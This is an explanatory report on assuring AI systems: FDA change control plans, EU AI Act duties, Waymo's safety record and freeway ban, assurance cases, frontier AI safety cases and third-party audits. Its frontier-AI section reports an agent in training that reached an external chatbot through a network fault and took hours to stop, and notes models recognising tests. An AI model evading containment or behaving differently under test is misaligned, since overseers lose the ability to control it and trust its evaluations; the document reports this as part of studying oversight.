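A regulator that requires a new application every time a model is retrained gives makers a reason to put off improvements. But if it lets them change the model freely, the product soon differs from the one it approved. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tries to avoid both problems with predetermined change control plans. In these plans, the maker of a medical device describes future changes, and the FDA reviews them before the device goes on sale. The maker can then carry out those changes without a new application for each.

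The FDA first issued its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), dates from August 2025 and covers the three main routes by which devices reach the American market. A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The makers of the invented X-ray tool might write:

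| Part of the plan | What the makers might commit to |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Retrain the model on images from new types of X-ray machine, for adult patients only |
| Protocol: data management | Two radiologists label each new image, and no patient is in both the training and the test set |
| Protocol: retraining | Keep the same network design and record every run |
| Protocol: performance evaluation | Test on 181 new positive cases, allow at most four misses, and compare each patient group with the old version |
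| Protocol: update procedures | Give hospitals 30 days' notice and let them return to the old version |
| Impact assessment | Estimate how extra flags would affect the queue, and say how to limit the harm |

The plan would not cover a version for children, or one that also looks for broken ribs, because the makers never described those changes.

One such plan covers Fibresolve, an AI tool that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated tool had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients it classifies correctly) that its makers had set for the original. No patient's data could be in both the training and the test set. The makers also had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

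Few devices authorised in 2024 had such plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 28 plans among 168 devices, or 16.7%, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. The FDA issued its guidance only in December 2024, so newer devices may well have plans more often. But more than 1,247 AI devices had authorisation by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, and an older device without a plan gets one only if its maker applies to add it.

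A change control plan is useful because makers want to retrain AI tools often, and the effects are hard to predict. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* gives a weaker reason, that AI models evolve as they meet new data, so a single approval is not enough. This overstates the difference from other software, because some AI tools, including Fibresolve and the invented X-ray tool, are "locked" and change only when their makers change them.

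An important weakness of these plans is that the maker runs the tests on each new version and decides whether it has passed, although the FDA reviews the method in advance. If the protocol sets no limit on attempts, a maker could test ten versions and report only one without violating it. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts and require the maker to record failures.

A change control plan also covers only the maker's changes to the device, so it does not help when a hospital's patients or habits change. *From Bench to Bedside* describes separate draft FDA guidance from 2025 that discusses plans for detecting drift and for responding to safety problems in use.

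### The European duties

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, and to use the data to check that the systems still meet the Act's requirements. Providers need a written plan for this monitoring, which forms part of the technical documentation. The duty applies whether performance falls because of an update or drift.

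Users have duties too, since they hold much of the data. A hospital would have to monitor the X-ray tool according to its makers' instructions. If it had reason to think the tool posed a risk, it would have to tell the makers and the authorities and suspend use. This is close to a legal stopping rule, but the Act does not specify how many missed collapses amount to a risk. The hospital would still need to set its own threshold.

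The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Selling the tool for use on children would qualify, but retraining it on images from a new machine would not if the provider had planned the retraining and the original assessment covered it. The Act explicitly makes the same exception for systems that keep learning in use. A hospital that substantially modifies the tool itself takes on the provider's duties.

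The European and American rules therefore reward makers in the same way for planning changes in advance. The European test is harder to apply to a gradual loss of accuracy. Suppose an unplanned update raises the tool's miss rate from 2% to 4%. Whether this affects compliance depends on what level of accuracy is "appropriate" under the Act, and the makers can argue either side. They could settle the question early by putting the 5% limit in the original assessment.

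For the X-ray tool, these duties start in August 2028, along with the duty to have a quality management system. Medical device rules already require makers to monitor their products after sale.

### Waymo's mileage and the freeway ban

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has unusually detailed evidence from real use. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 1,020 such crashes, compared with about 180 for Waymo's cars.

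This is strong evidence that the cars reduce injuries on the streets where they were tested. The count includes crashes that were other drivers' fault. Waymo raised the human figure to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police, but the reduction would still be about 74% without that adjustment. In an outside study of about 50 million of the miles, driven from 2021 to 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). However, the combined figure does not show that Waymo's rate in Austin was higher than the human one.

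Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars to fix their software after at least 13 such entries (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). The rides were resuming by late July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). Cars then began entering closed lanes again, with eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

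On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The department's reasons, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, were that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, another had apparently tried to get past a highway patrol traffic break, and corrective measures after the May incidents had not solved the problem. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide and issued another recall, for which it had no final remedy by the end of the month.

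The mileage and the ban are compatible, because they concern different claims:

| Part of the claim | What the mileage supports | What freeway service required |
|---|---|---|
| Property | How often the cars are in crashes that injure someone | How often they enter closed lanes |
| Limit | Fewer than average human drivers in the same areas | Few enough to protect road workers |
| Conditions | Surface streets in five areas | Freeways with construction closures |
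| Version | All software used through June 2026, combined | The software in use that autumn |

Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison because its cars have driven too few miles on them. Even if it had included them, the closed-lane incidents would not have affected the injury rate, since Waymo says none of them caused a collision or an injury. But eleven entries without an injury are too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, an injury risk of up to about 24% per entry. Waymo also says its cars have not driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths, although their total is close to the 275 million death-free miles in RAND's calculation.

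Waymo judges whether a new release is safe enough before release, in a separate safety case. It uses the crash data afterwards to check whether its process works, not as proof that the release is safe enough. The freeway incidents are a reason to doubt the part of the process that covered closures, but they do not show whether the June fix failed or the cars met circumstances it was never meant to cover.

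A software update meant to fix a safety problem needs its own evidence from use that it works. The federal road safety regulator is investigating whether another of Waymo's fixes, a software update, failed to stop its cars from passing stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update.

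Nobody can say whether the ban will prevent more injuries than it causes, because no comparison for freeways has been published. The case against it is that the episodes were, in Waymo's words, "largely isolated incidents", that people also drive into work zones, and that some passengers who lose a driverless ride will travel with a human driver who may be more likely to crash. But California had already seen one round of corrections fall short, and it restricted only the roads where the problem arose. The cars still run on city streets, where the evidence for their safety is good.

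Before California lifts its ban on Waymo's cars using freeways, it wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Someone will have to define "reliably" with a number. For example, to show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they approach, Waymo would need about 3,000 approaches in which no car entered the closure. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can take over if a car heads for a closed lane. If a car enters one and Waymo changes the software, the count has to start again.

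## Joining the evidence in an assurance case

The invented hospital would now have four kinds of evidence about its X-ray tool: a test on stored images, a trial with its own radiologists, the makers' quality records and a weekly chart of misses. None of these alone would show whether patients are safe. The test left out the radiologists, the trial lasted only a month, and the quality records cover only how people worked. In an assurance case, somebody explains how the evidence fits together, in enough detail for another person to dispute the reasoning.

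### The parts of a case

The writers of an assurance case begin with a top claim, the statement that people will rely on. They divide it into sub-claims that are easier to check, and keep dividing until evidence can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning that links the levels. The case should also list its assumptions, which the argument needs but does not prove, and the known doubts, which are reasons to think some step might fail. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 sets requirements for this structure. Many engineers draw it as a tree of boxes, although numbered paragraphs work as well.

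Putting all the evidence into one argument can expose gaps between teams' reviews. Kapusta and colleagues describe how defence organisations review performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics separately. A security team may look for familiar software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both could approve the robot without checking whether an enemy could make it move dangerously by placing a specially designed patch in front of its camera. In a single assurance case, the claim that the robot moves safely would need evidence from both teams. Kapusta and colleagues expect teams to reuse their existing reports, so building the case should not require repeating every test.

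### A short case for the X-ray tool

The hospital's earlier hazard analysis set a limit of two serious harms a year from collapsed lungs that the tool leaves unflagged. The hospital can make that limit its top claim:

> For the next twelve months, unflagged collapsed lungs lead to serious harm at an average rate of no more than two patients a year.

Four sub-claims could support it:

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Kind of work |
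|---|---|---|
| 1. The version that passed the test misses at most 5% of the hospital's collapsed lungs | Three misses in 181 cases from the hospital's own machines, where the plan allowed four | Verification |
| 2. At most one in 100 patients with an unflagged collapse comes to serious harm | A 30-day trial in which radiologists opened every unflagged X-ray within an hour, and the doctors' estimate of the harm from such a wait | Validation |
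| 3. The test figures are right, and the hospital runs the version that passed | Records of who labelled each image, how many versions the makers tried and what the hospital installed | Quality assurance |
| 4. If any of this stops being true, the hospital switches off the flags before the extra harm breaks the limit | The nightly check on stored X-rays, the weekly control chart and the written stopping rule | Quality control |

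With 3,650 collapsed lungs a year, the formula from the hazard analysis gives at most about 1.8 serious harms. It gives two at 4,000 collapses, so the argument depends on there being fewer than 4,000 a year. If the hospital takes over another emergency department, someone has to revise the case even though the tool has not changed.

A team that treats AI assurance as final testing would supply only the evidence in the first row. Its test result might come from the tenth version the makers tried, or from a version the hospital never installed. A team that relied on a quality certificate would have the evidence in the third row but no miss rate.

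The argument in the table is valid in the logician's sense that ISO/IEC/IEEE use, because if the four sub-claims and the assumption are true, the top claim must be true. Without the fourth sub-claim it would be invalid, since a tool that performed well in March could get worse by November. A valid argument can still be unsound if a premise is false. For example, if a technician installed the wrong version, the third sub-claim would be false and the case would prove nothing about the hospital's patients. Reviewers can therefore look for faults in both the logic and the premises. They can check the logic at a desk, but someone has to inspect the installed software to check the premises.

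### Seeking out doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a way of writing cases that they call Assurance 2.0. Its main demand is that the writers look for reasons why the case might be wrong, and record each one along with what they did about it. They call such a reason a defeater. Some defeaters are counter-evidence against a claim, such as a ward's report of a collapse that nobody found for a day. Others leave the claim alone but weaken a step that leads to it, such as the discovery that many test patients already had chest drains. The hospital's record might include these:

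| Doubt | What the hospital did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model may be recognising chest drains | Removed patients with drains from the test and replaced them with untreated ones | Resolved: the tool still passed |
| The control chart may take eight weeks to show that the miss rate has doubled from 3% to 6% | Worked out the cost: about 17 extra misses, or 0.2 serious harms | Accepted |
| Radiologists may read unflagged X-rays less carefully as they come to trust the tool | Mixed known collapses into their work and counted how many they found | Open: repeat every three months |
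| The figure of one harm in 100 is mostly the doctors' judgement | Compared it with the trial, which had nine unflagged collapses and no serious harm | Open: nine cases rule out only rates above 28% |

The last row is the most useful, because it shows that the case depends heavily on an estimate that the trial could barely test. The hospital does have some margin, since the doctors estimated that the guard's one-hour rule would cut the rate to one in 400, and the true rate could be four times that without exceeding the limit.

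Assurance 2.0 also favours arguments in which the sub-claims guarantee the conclusion, as they do here, over ones in which they only make it likely. The hospital's fourth sub-claim comes close to a premise that nothing else goes wrong, which a sceptic could say anyone can add to get such a guarantee. Stating it is still worthwhile, because somebody then has to say how the hospital would notice a change and who would act on it.

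### How doubts add up

Suppose the hospital is 95% sure of each of the four sub-claims. Because the argument is valid, the top claim can be false only if at least one sub-claim is false (leaving aside the assumption about the number of cases). The chance of that is at most the sum of the four doubts, 4 × 5% = 20%, so the hospital can be at least 80% sure of the top claim, however the doubts are related. If they are independent, the chance that all four sub-claims are true is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If a single cause would make all four false together, that chance is 95%.

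| Necessary steps, each 95% certain | Worst case | Independent doubts | Doubts that coincide completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 81% | 95% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 20 | 0% | 36% | 95% |

To be 95% sure of the top claim in the worst case, the hospital would have to be 98.75% sure of each of its four sub-claims. With four steps, it hardly matters whether the doubts are independent. A long argument can give little confidence in its conclusion even when every step looks convincing.

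An assurance case needs all of its steps to hold, so it is better for the steps to fail together than on separate occasions. A guard, by contrast, is weaker when its checks miss the same problems.

These percentages are also hard to obtain. The 95% confidence from an acceptance test is not a 95% probability that the tool is good, because that probability also depends on how likely the tool was to be good before the test. The plan with 181 cases passes about 96% of tools that miss 1% of collapses and about 5% of tools that miss just over 5%, so the good tool is roughly 20 times as likely to pass as the bad one. If the hospital thought the two equally likely beforehand, it can be about 95% sure after a pass that the tool is good. If it thought that only one tool in ten on the market was good, it can be only 69% sure.

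The same comparison shows how strong a quality certificate is as evidence. Suppose 80% of the makers of good tools have one, and so do 60% of the makers of bad tools. A hospital that thought a tool equally likely to be good or bad would be only 57% sure it was good after learning that its maker was certified. Assurance 2.0 recommends judging evidence this way, by how well it separates the claim from its opposite.

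For most other sub-claims, someone has to guess. *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA, showed that the methods it reviewed for calculating confidence could give implausible results. That is a good reason not to present a figure such as "81% safe" as the overall conclusion of a case. These calculations are still useful for finding the weakest step, and for warning a reader that a conclusion may be implausible even if each of the twenty steps behind it is plausible.

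### Standards that require a case

Some standards require a developer to write such an argument, while others mainly list what the developer must do. UL 4600, which the American safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case for each self-driving car or other autonomous product it covers. It lists many hazards and common mistakes that the case must address, but it sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular road test. The developer decides what evidence is enough and must defend that choice.

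DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, mainly prescribes activities, such as tracing requirements to code and measuring coverage. It doesn't spell out the argument behind those activities, which Holloway had to reconstruct in *Explicate '78* (2015).

With a list of activities, an auditor can check whether a team did the work, two auditors will usually agree, and a small company knows in advance what the job will cost. The list also preserves lessons from old failures that a new team might miss. But it can fail when the technology changes. For example, a team can measure coverage on a neural network and report 100% after one X-ray, which completes the activity without teaching the team anything. The team would notice the problem if it had to write down which claim that figure supports.

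Assurance cases suit new technology better for this reason, but they are harder to judge. An assessor has to understand each argument individually, and another assessor might reach a different verdict. A list of activities is probably the better choice where the engineering is settled. Since it is not settled for learned components, a sensible compromise is to keep the useful activities as evidence and require an argument for what each one shows.

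ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, both sets out activities for the whole life of an AI component, including work on its data, and calls for an assurance argument about the component that can feed into the case for the whole vehicle. ISO published it in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", a provisional type of document. ISO must turn such a document into another kind of standard or withdraw it within three years, though it can extend that period once.

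### The UN rules on automated driving

International vehicle rules now also include the safety case. On 24 June 2026, the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted rules for fully driverless systems. The rules combine a safety case with a safety management system, the safety counterpart of a quality management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

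The forum adopted two texts because countries control vehicles in two ways. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. It is numbered 185 in amendments summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. This second text binds manufacturers only where a country has written it into national law.

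According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global text requires a manufacturer to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after sale. The safety case must show that the automated driving system can safely perform the entire driving task. UN News (2026) adds that the management system must be audited and that simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria. The rules therefore require nearly every kind of evidence in the hospital's table.

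The draft rules for autonomous vehicles contain fewer fixed pass marks than most vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs records that Japan's representative, who helped to lead the drafting, told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) makes a similar point about the draft, contrasting the safety case with a single measure of performance.

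The argument for this flexibility is strong, because a car can pass a fixed set of track tests and still drive into a closed freeway lane. But a manufacturer must show an absence of "unreasonable" risk, and approval authorities in different countries may disagree about what is reasonable. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (FIA, 2026), Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology". That seems right, since no authority has yet had time to judge many cases under them.

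### Objections to assurance cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objected in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that making a safety case encourages confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to find some. She wanted engineers to spend their effort on finding ways it could be unsafe.

The record of doubts in Assurance 2.0 partly addresses this. It requires writers to look for counter-evidence, but if they choose their own doubts, they may pick the ones they can answer. A night-shift radiologist who dislikes the tool, or an outside reviewer, would give the hospital a list of doubts that are harder to answer.

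A worse failure is a case that nobody has thought through. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably touched a hot-air pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The company had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", yet the case was accepted.

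Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the safety case as a document to finish. The long record was also weaker evidence than it looked, because the air force had added equipment for air-to-air refuelling after the aircraft entered service. The early years were therefore partly evidence about a different system.

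The Nimrod's safety case arguably did harm, because it gave people a reason to stop worrying. But Haddon-Cave also thought that it had been the best opportunity to find the danger, and that careful work would have found it. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, write them with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. The hospital could follow this advice by keeping its case to a few pages and leaving the flags off until every serious doubt has a named owner.

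The evidence that assurance cases prevent accidents is thin. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people, and serious leaks of oil and gas later became less frequent. But a new regulator took over at about the same time and companies improved their equipment, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the cases. Defenders reply that standards that list required activities have the same problem. Airliners whose software follows DO-178C have an excellent record, but there is no similar fleet without it to compare them with.

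The reply implies that assurance cases and checklists are equally well supported, but neither has much direct evidence behind it. Researchers could get better evidence from an inexpensive experiment. They could plant faults in the design of an X-ray tool, have some teams write an assurance case and others follow a checklist, and count the faults each group finds. This would test whether writing the argument helps people notice faults, though it would not measure accidents.

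### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have begun to use the idea. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) on such a model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the safeguards such a case would have to cover: training a model to behave as its developers intend, confining it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does.

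A model moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff and then to outside customers. Before each move, OpenAI reviews the safety of both the model and its safeguards, and it may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

The September guidelines directly address confirmation bias. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that after a training team writes its case, another team member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, the company starts a plan to pause every run that depends on it. This procedure is better than the one used for the Nimrod,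 though the dissenter and the leaders all work for a company that wants the model.

An assurance case has to cover both whether a model can reach the internet and how quickly staff can stop it if it does, as an incident showed eight days before OpenAI published the guidelines. OpenAI trains its models without internet access, but on 20 September an agent in training sent questions to an external chatbot through a fault in the system that translates internet names into addresses. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. A sub-claim that the model could not reach the internet would have been false, and a sub-claim that staff would stop a model that did would have been true only if the case allowed them hours. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers and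 a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

### Scoring the developers' commitments

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies that twelve developers had published, before these changes, on how they would handle catastrophic risks. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored each policy against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

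The study uses "assurance processes" more narrowly than ISO/IEC/IEEE standards use "assurance". The term covers processes, such as safety cases, that give positive evidence of safety when security and safeguards against misuse are not enough, chiefly against the risk that people lose control of a model. A security audit showing that thieves cannot copy the model would also support a claim, but Stelling and colleagues classify it as containment.

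By this definition, assurance processes were the weakest area of risk treatment, the part of the study about reducing risks. The median score was 6%. OpenAI scored highest, at 30%, and nine of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. Three companies said they intended to develop such processes but gave few details. Only Google DeepMind clearly acknowledged the processes would depend on assumptions, and it did not state them for any particular process. A reader of these frameworks would struggle to fill in the hospital's table for any of the models.

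Some other results in the study were at least as poor. No company scored above 10% on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, or on setting numerical limits for its safeguards against misuse, such as the maximum share of bypass attempts that may succeed. A hazard that nobody looks for never gets into a safety case, and without numerical limits, a claim about a safeguard is as hard to refute as "the tool is safe".

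The scores measure written commitments, so they are weak evidence about how safe any model was. A company may do more or less than it promises, and the study could not establish which. Judging whether a criterion is "partially" or "moderately" met is also subjective, and SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The low scores are still good evidence that outsiders had little to hold the companies to.

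Stelling and colleagues list three arguments usually found in safety cases for these models: that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. OpenAI earned its best mark on assurance partly for an argument of the first kind, its stated aim that a model "is not capable of carrying out tasks autonomously". That argument is disappearing, as OpenAI has since set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics. The third argument depends on tests that models increasingly recognise as tests, and OpenAI accepts that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone during research. For now, safety cases depend mostly on the second argument, so a developer's case is only as good as its evidence that the safeguards hold against a model trying to get past them.

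## Having assurance checked by outsiders

OpenAI's dissent reports come from its own staff, and the invented hospital has a similar problem. The X-ray tool's makers want to sell it, and the managers who chose it would prefer not to learn that they chose badly. Accountants deal with such problems by having a qualified person with no stake in the result give an opinion based on stated criteria.

Assurance under ISAE 3000, the international standard for such work outside financial accounts, involves three parties: the people responsible for what is being assessed, the practitioner who assesses it, and the users who rely on the report. For the tool, these might be the makers, a testing laboratory and the hospital. The laboratory would need criteria, such as at most four misses in 181 collapsed lungs, and enough evidence to judge whether the tool meets them.

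The standard allows two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence for a positive conclusion, such as "the tool met the criteria". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and reports only having found nothing to suggest that the tool failed the criteria. A buyer in a hurry could take the two statements to mean the same thing.

### First, second and third parties

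ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for checking things against requirements, classifies assessments by who carries them out. When the makers of a tool test it themselves, that is a first-party assessment. When a hospital tests the tool because it intends to use it, that is a second-party assessment. A third-party assessment is done by someone who neither supplies the tool nor has a user's interest in it.

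The makers know the tool best, but they also benefit most if it passes. The hospital knows less about it but has a strong reason to get the right answer, at least until it signs the contract. A third party should have no preference about the result. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, expects outsiders to reduce conflicts of interest and bring more varied expertise. It also warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and outsiders face the same problem.

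An outsider can examine a company's procedures or its product, and for medical devices the choice can greatly affect patients. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while the German firm TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. The auditors announced their visits, and the company hid the silicone before they arrived. A laboratory test of a few implants bought from a surgeon would probably have exposed the fraud. European rules now require assessors of many medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples.

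### What a buyer has to decide

A hospital that wants an outside assessment of the hypothetical tool has six choices to make:

| Choice | Cheaper option | More demanding option |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model, on stored X-rays | The model, the guard and the radiologists together |
| Access | The tool's answers only | The training records, the test history and the model itself |
| Criteria | The makers' own release procedure | The hospital's limits on misses and false alarms |
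| Level of confidence | Limited | Reasonable |
| Who pays | The makers, who choose the assessor | A group of hospitals, which chooses the assessor |
| What the assessor publishes | A certificate | A full report, with exclusions and failed versions |

The less demanding options may be enough if the flags only reorder a queue that radiologists clear every few hours. If nobody reads the unflagged X-rays, the hospital needs the more demanding options.

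Hospitals can share part of the cost. Suppose a demanding assessment costs £80,000. Twenty hospitals could pay £4,000 each for one examination of the training records and test history, but each would still need a trial on its own patients. If buyers don't share the cost, smaller ones may not get such an assessment. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* warns of a two-tier market in which the organisations least able to absorb a failure are also the least able to pay for a thorough evaluation. Resaro sells assurance, so it gains if buyers accept this argument, but the arithmetic supports it.

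### The British roadmap

In September 2025 the UK government published its plan for building a market in third-party assurance. The government counted more than 524 companies in AI assurance, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, or just under £2 million each. It thought this contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fell, which would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. Third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market, so the count overstates how many outside firms are available to check AI systems.

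The government named four barriers, which Tech Monitor summarised, and promised an action on each. The actions in this table come from techUK, the technology trade body, and the size of the fund from Burges Salmon:

| Barrier | Promised action |
|---|---|
| Buyers cannot judge the quality of assurance | A consortium to work towards a recognised profession |
| Too few people have the skills | A framework of skills and competencies |
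| Assessors cannot get information about the systems | Guidance on what developers should share |
| Methods lag behind AI | An £11 million innovation fund |

According to wildandempty's *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, the government considered three ways to raise quality: credentials for individual assessors, certification of their methods, and accreditation of their firms. Starting with people made sense because nobody can certify a method until experts agree on one. However, a well-qualified assessor can still use a poor method.

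The Starmer government, which made these promises, left office in 2026, and the official website labels the roadmap as a paper from that government. The next government could keep the consortium and the fund, but the roadmap does not legally require it to. In their 2026 series, Partnership on AI and Resaro still found that AI had no equivalent of the independent tests, product standards and professional liability that protect buyers in older industries.

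### Two routes in Europe

Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale in the EU, the AI Act requires a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. On one route, the provider checks its own quality system and technical documentation, then signs a declaration. On the other, the provider pays a notified body to do the checking. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that a national authority has judged competent and independent.

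For most of the uses that the EU AI Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own systems, with no outside check before sale. Providers of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may do this only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Unless more harmonised standards are available alongside EN 18286 before the duties apply, these providers will need an outside assessor, called a notified body.

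AI in a regulated product follows the rules for that product. EU medical device rules already require a notified body to assess most diagnostic software, including the hypothetical X-ray tool. Under the AI Act, that body could see the training and test data. It would have to run its own tests if the maker's tests did not satisfy it, and could examine the model if other checks had proved insufficient. The body could therefore check much of what the hospital could not check alone.

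Self-assessment is cheaper and avoids a queue for scarce assessors, and authorities can still investigate a system after it goes on sale. But a faulty hiring tool could reject thousands of good applicants before anyone outside the company looks at it.

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, is voluntary and separate from both routes. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that grant it. It adds to the general standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, with rules on the AI knowledge auditors need and how long an audit should take. Under the general standard, a certifier that has advised on a management system must wait at least two years before certifying it. These rules make the certificate more trustworthy, but it still covers only the organisation.

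### American audit laws

Illinois requires the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to undergo an independent audit every year. The requirement starts in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that the law also covers auditors' access and the retention and publication of their results. The coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on the wording of this one.

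The same law requires each developer to publish its own framework for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor can check whether a company follows its framework, but vague commitments are easy to keep, and Stelling and colleagues found many in the frameworks they scored.

Two other states have started with the auditors. California's SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for independent verification organisations, the American term for bodies that check AI developers. Its AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia's HB 797 asks a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

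Other proposals differ on who should do the checking. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes plans for a single independent testing body, for government approval before release, and for outside assessors who work inside AI companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on independent verification. But Congress remains deadlocked and President Trump opposes federal legislation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

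### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
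2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Listed companies handle their accounts in much the same way, with managers' controls, internal auditors, an external auditor and an audit committee. But a financial auditor applies accounting standards that someone other than the client wrote, and the law requires the company to have an audit. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a passage from the accord that leaves open the possibility of legal requirements: "Over time, it may make sense to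 codify these steps into laws and regulations".

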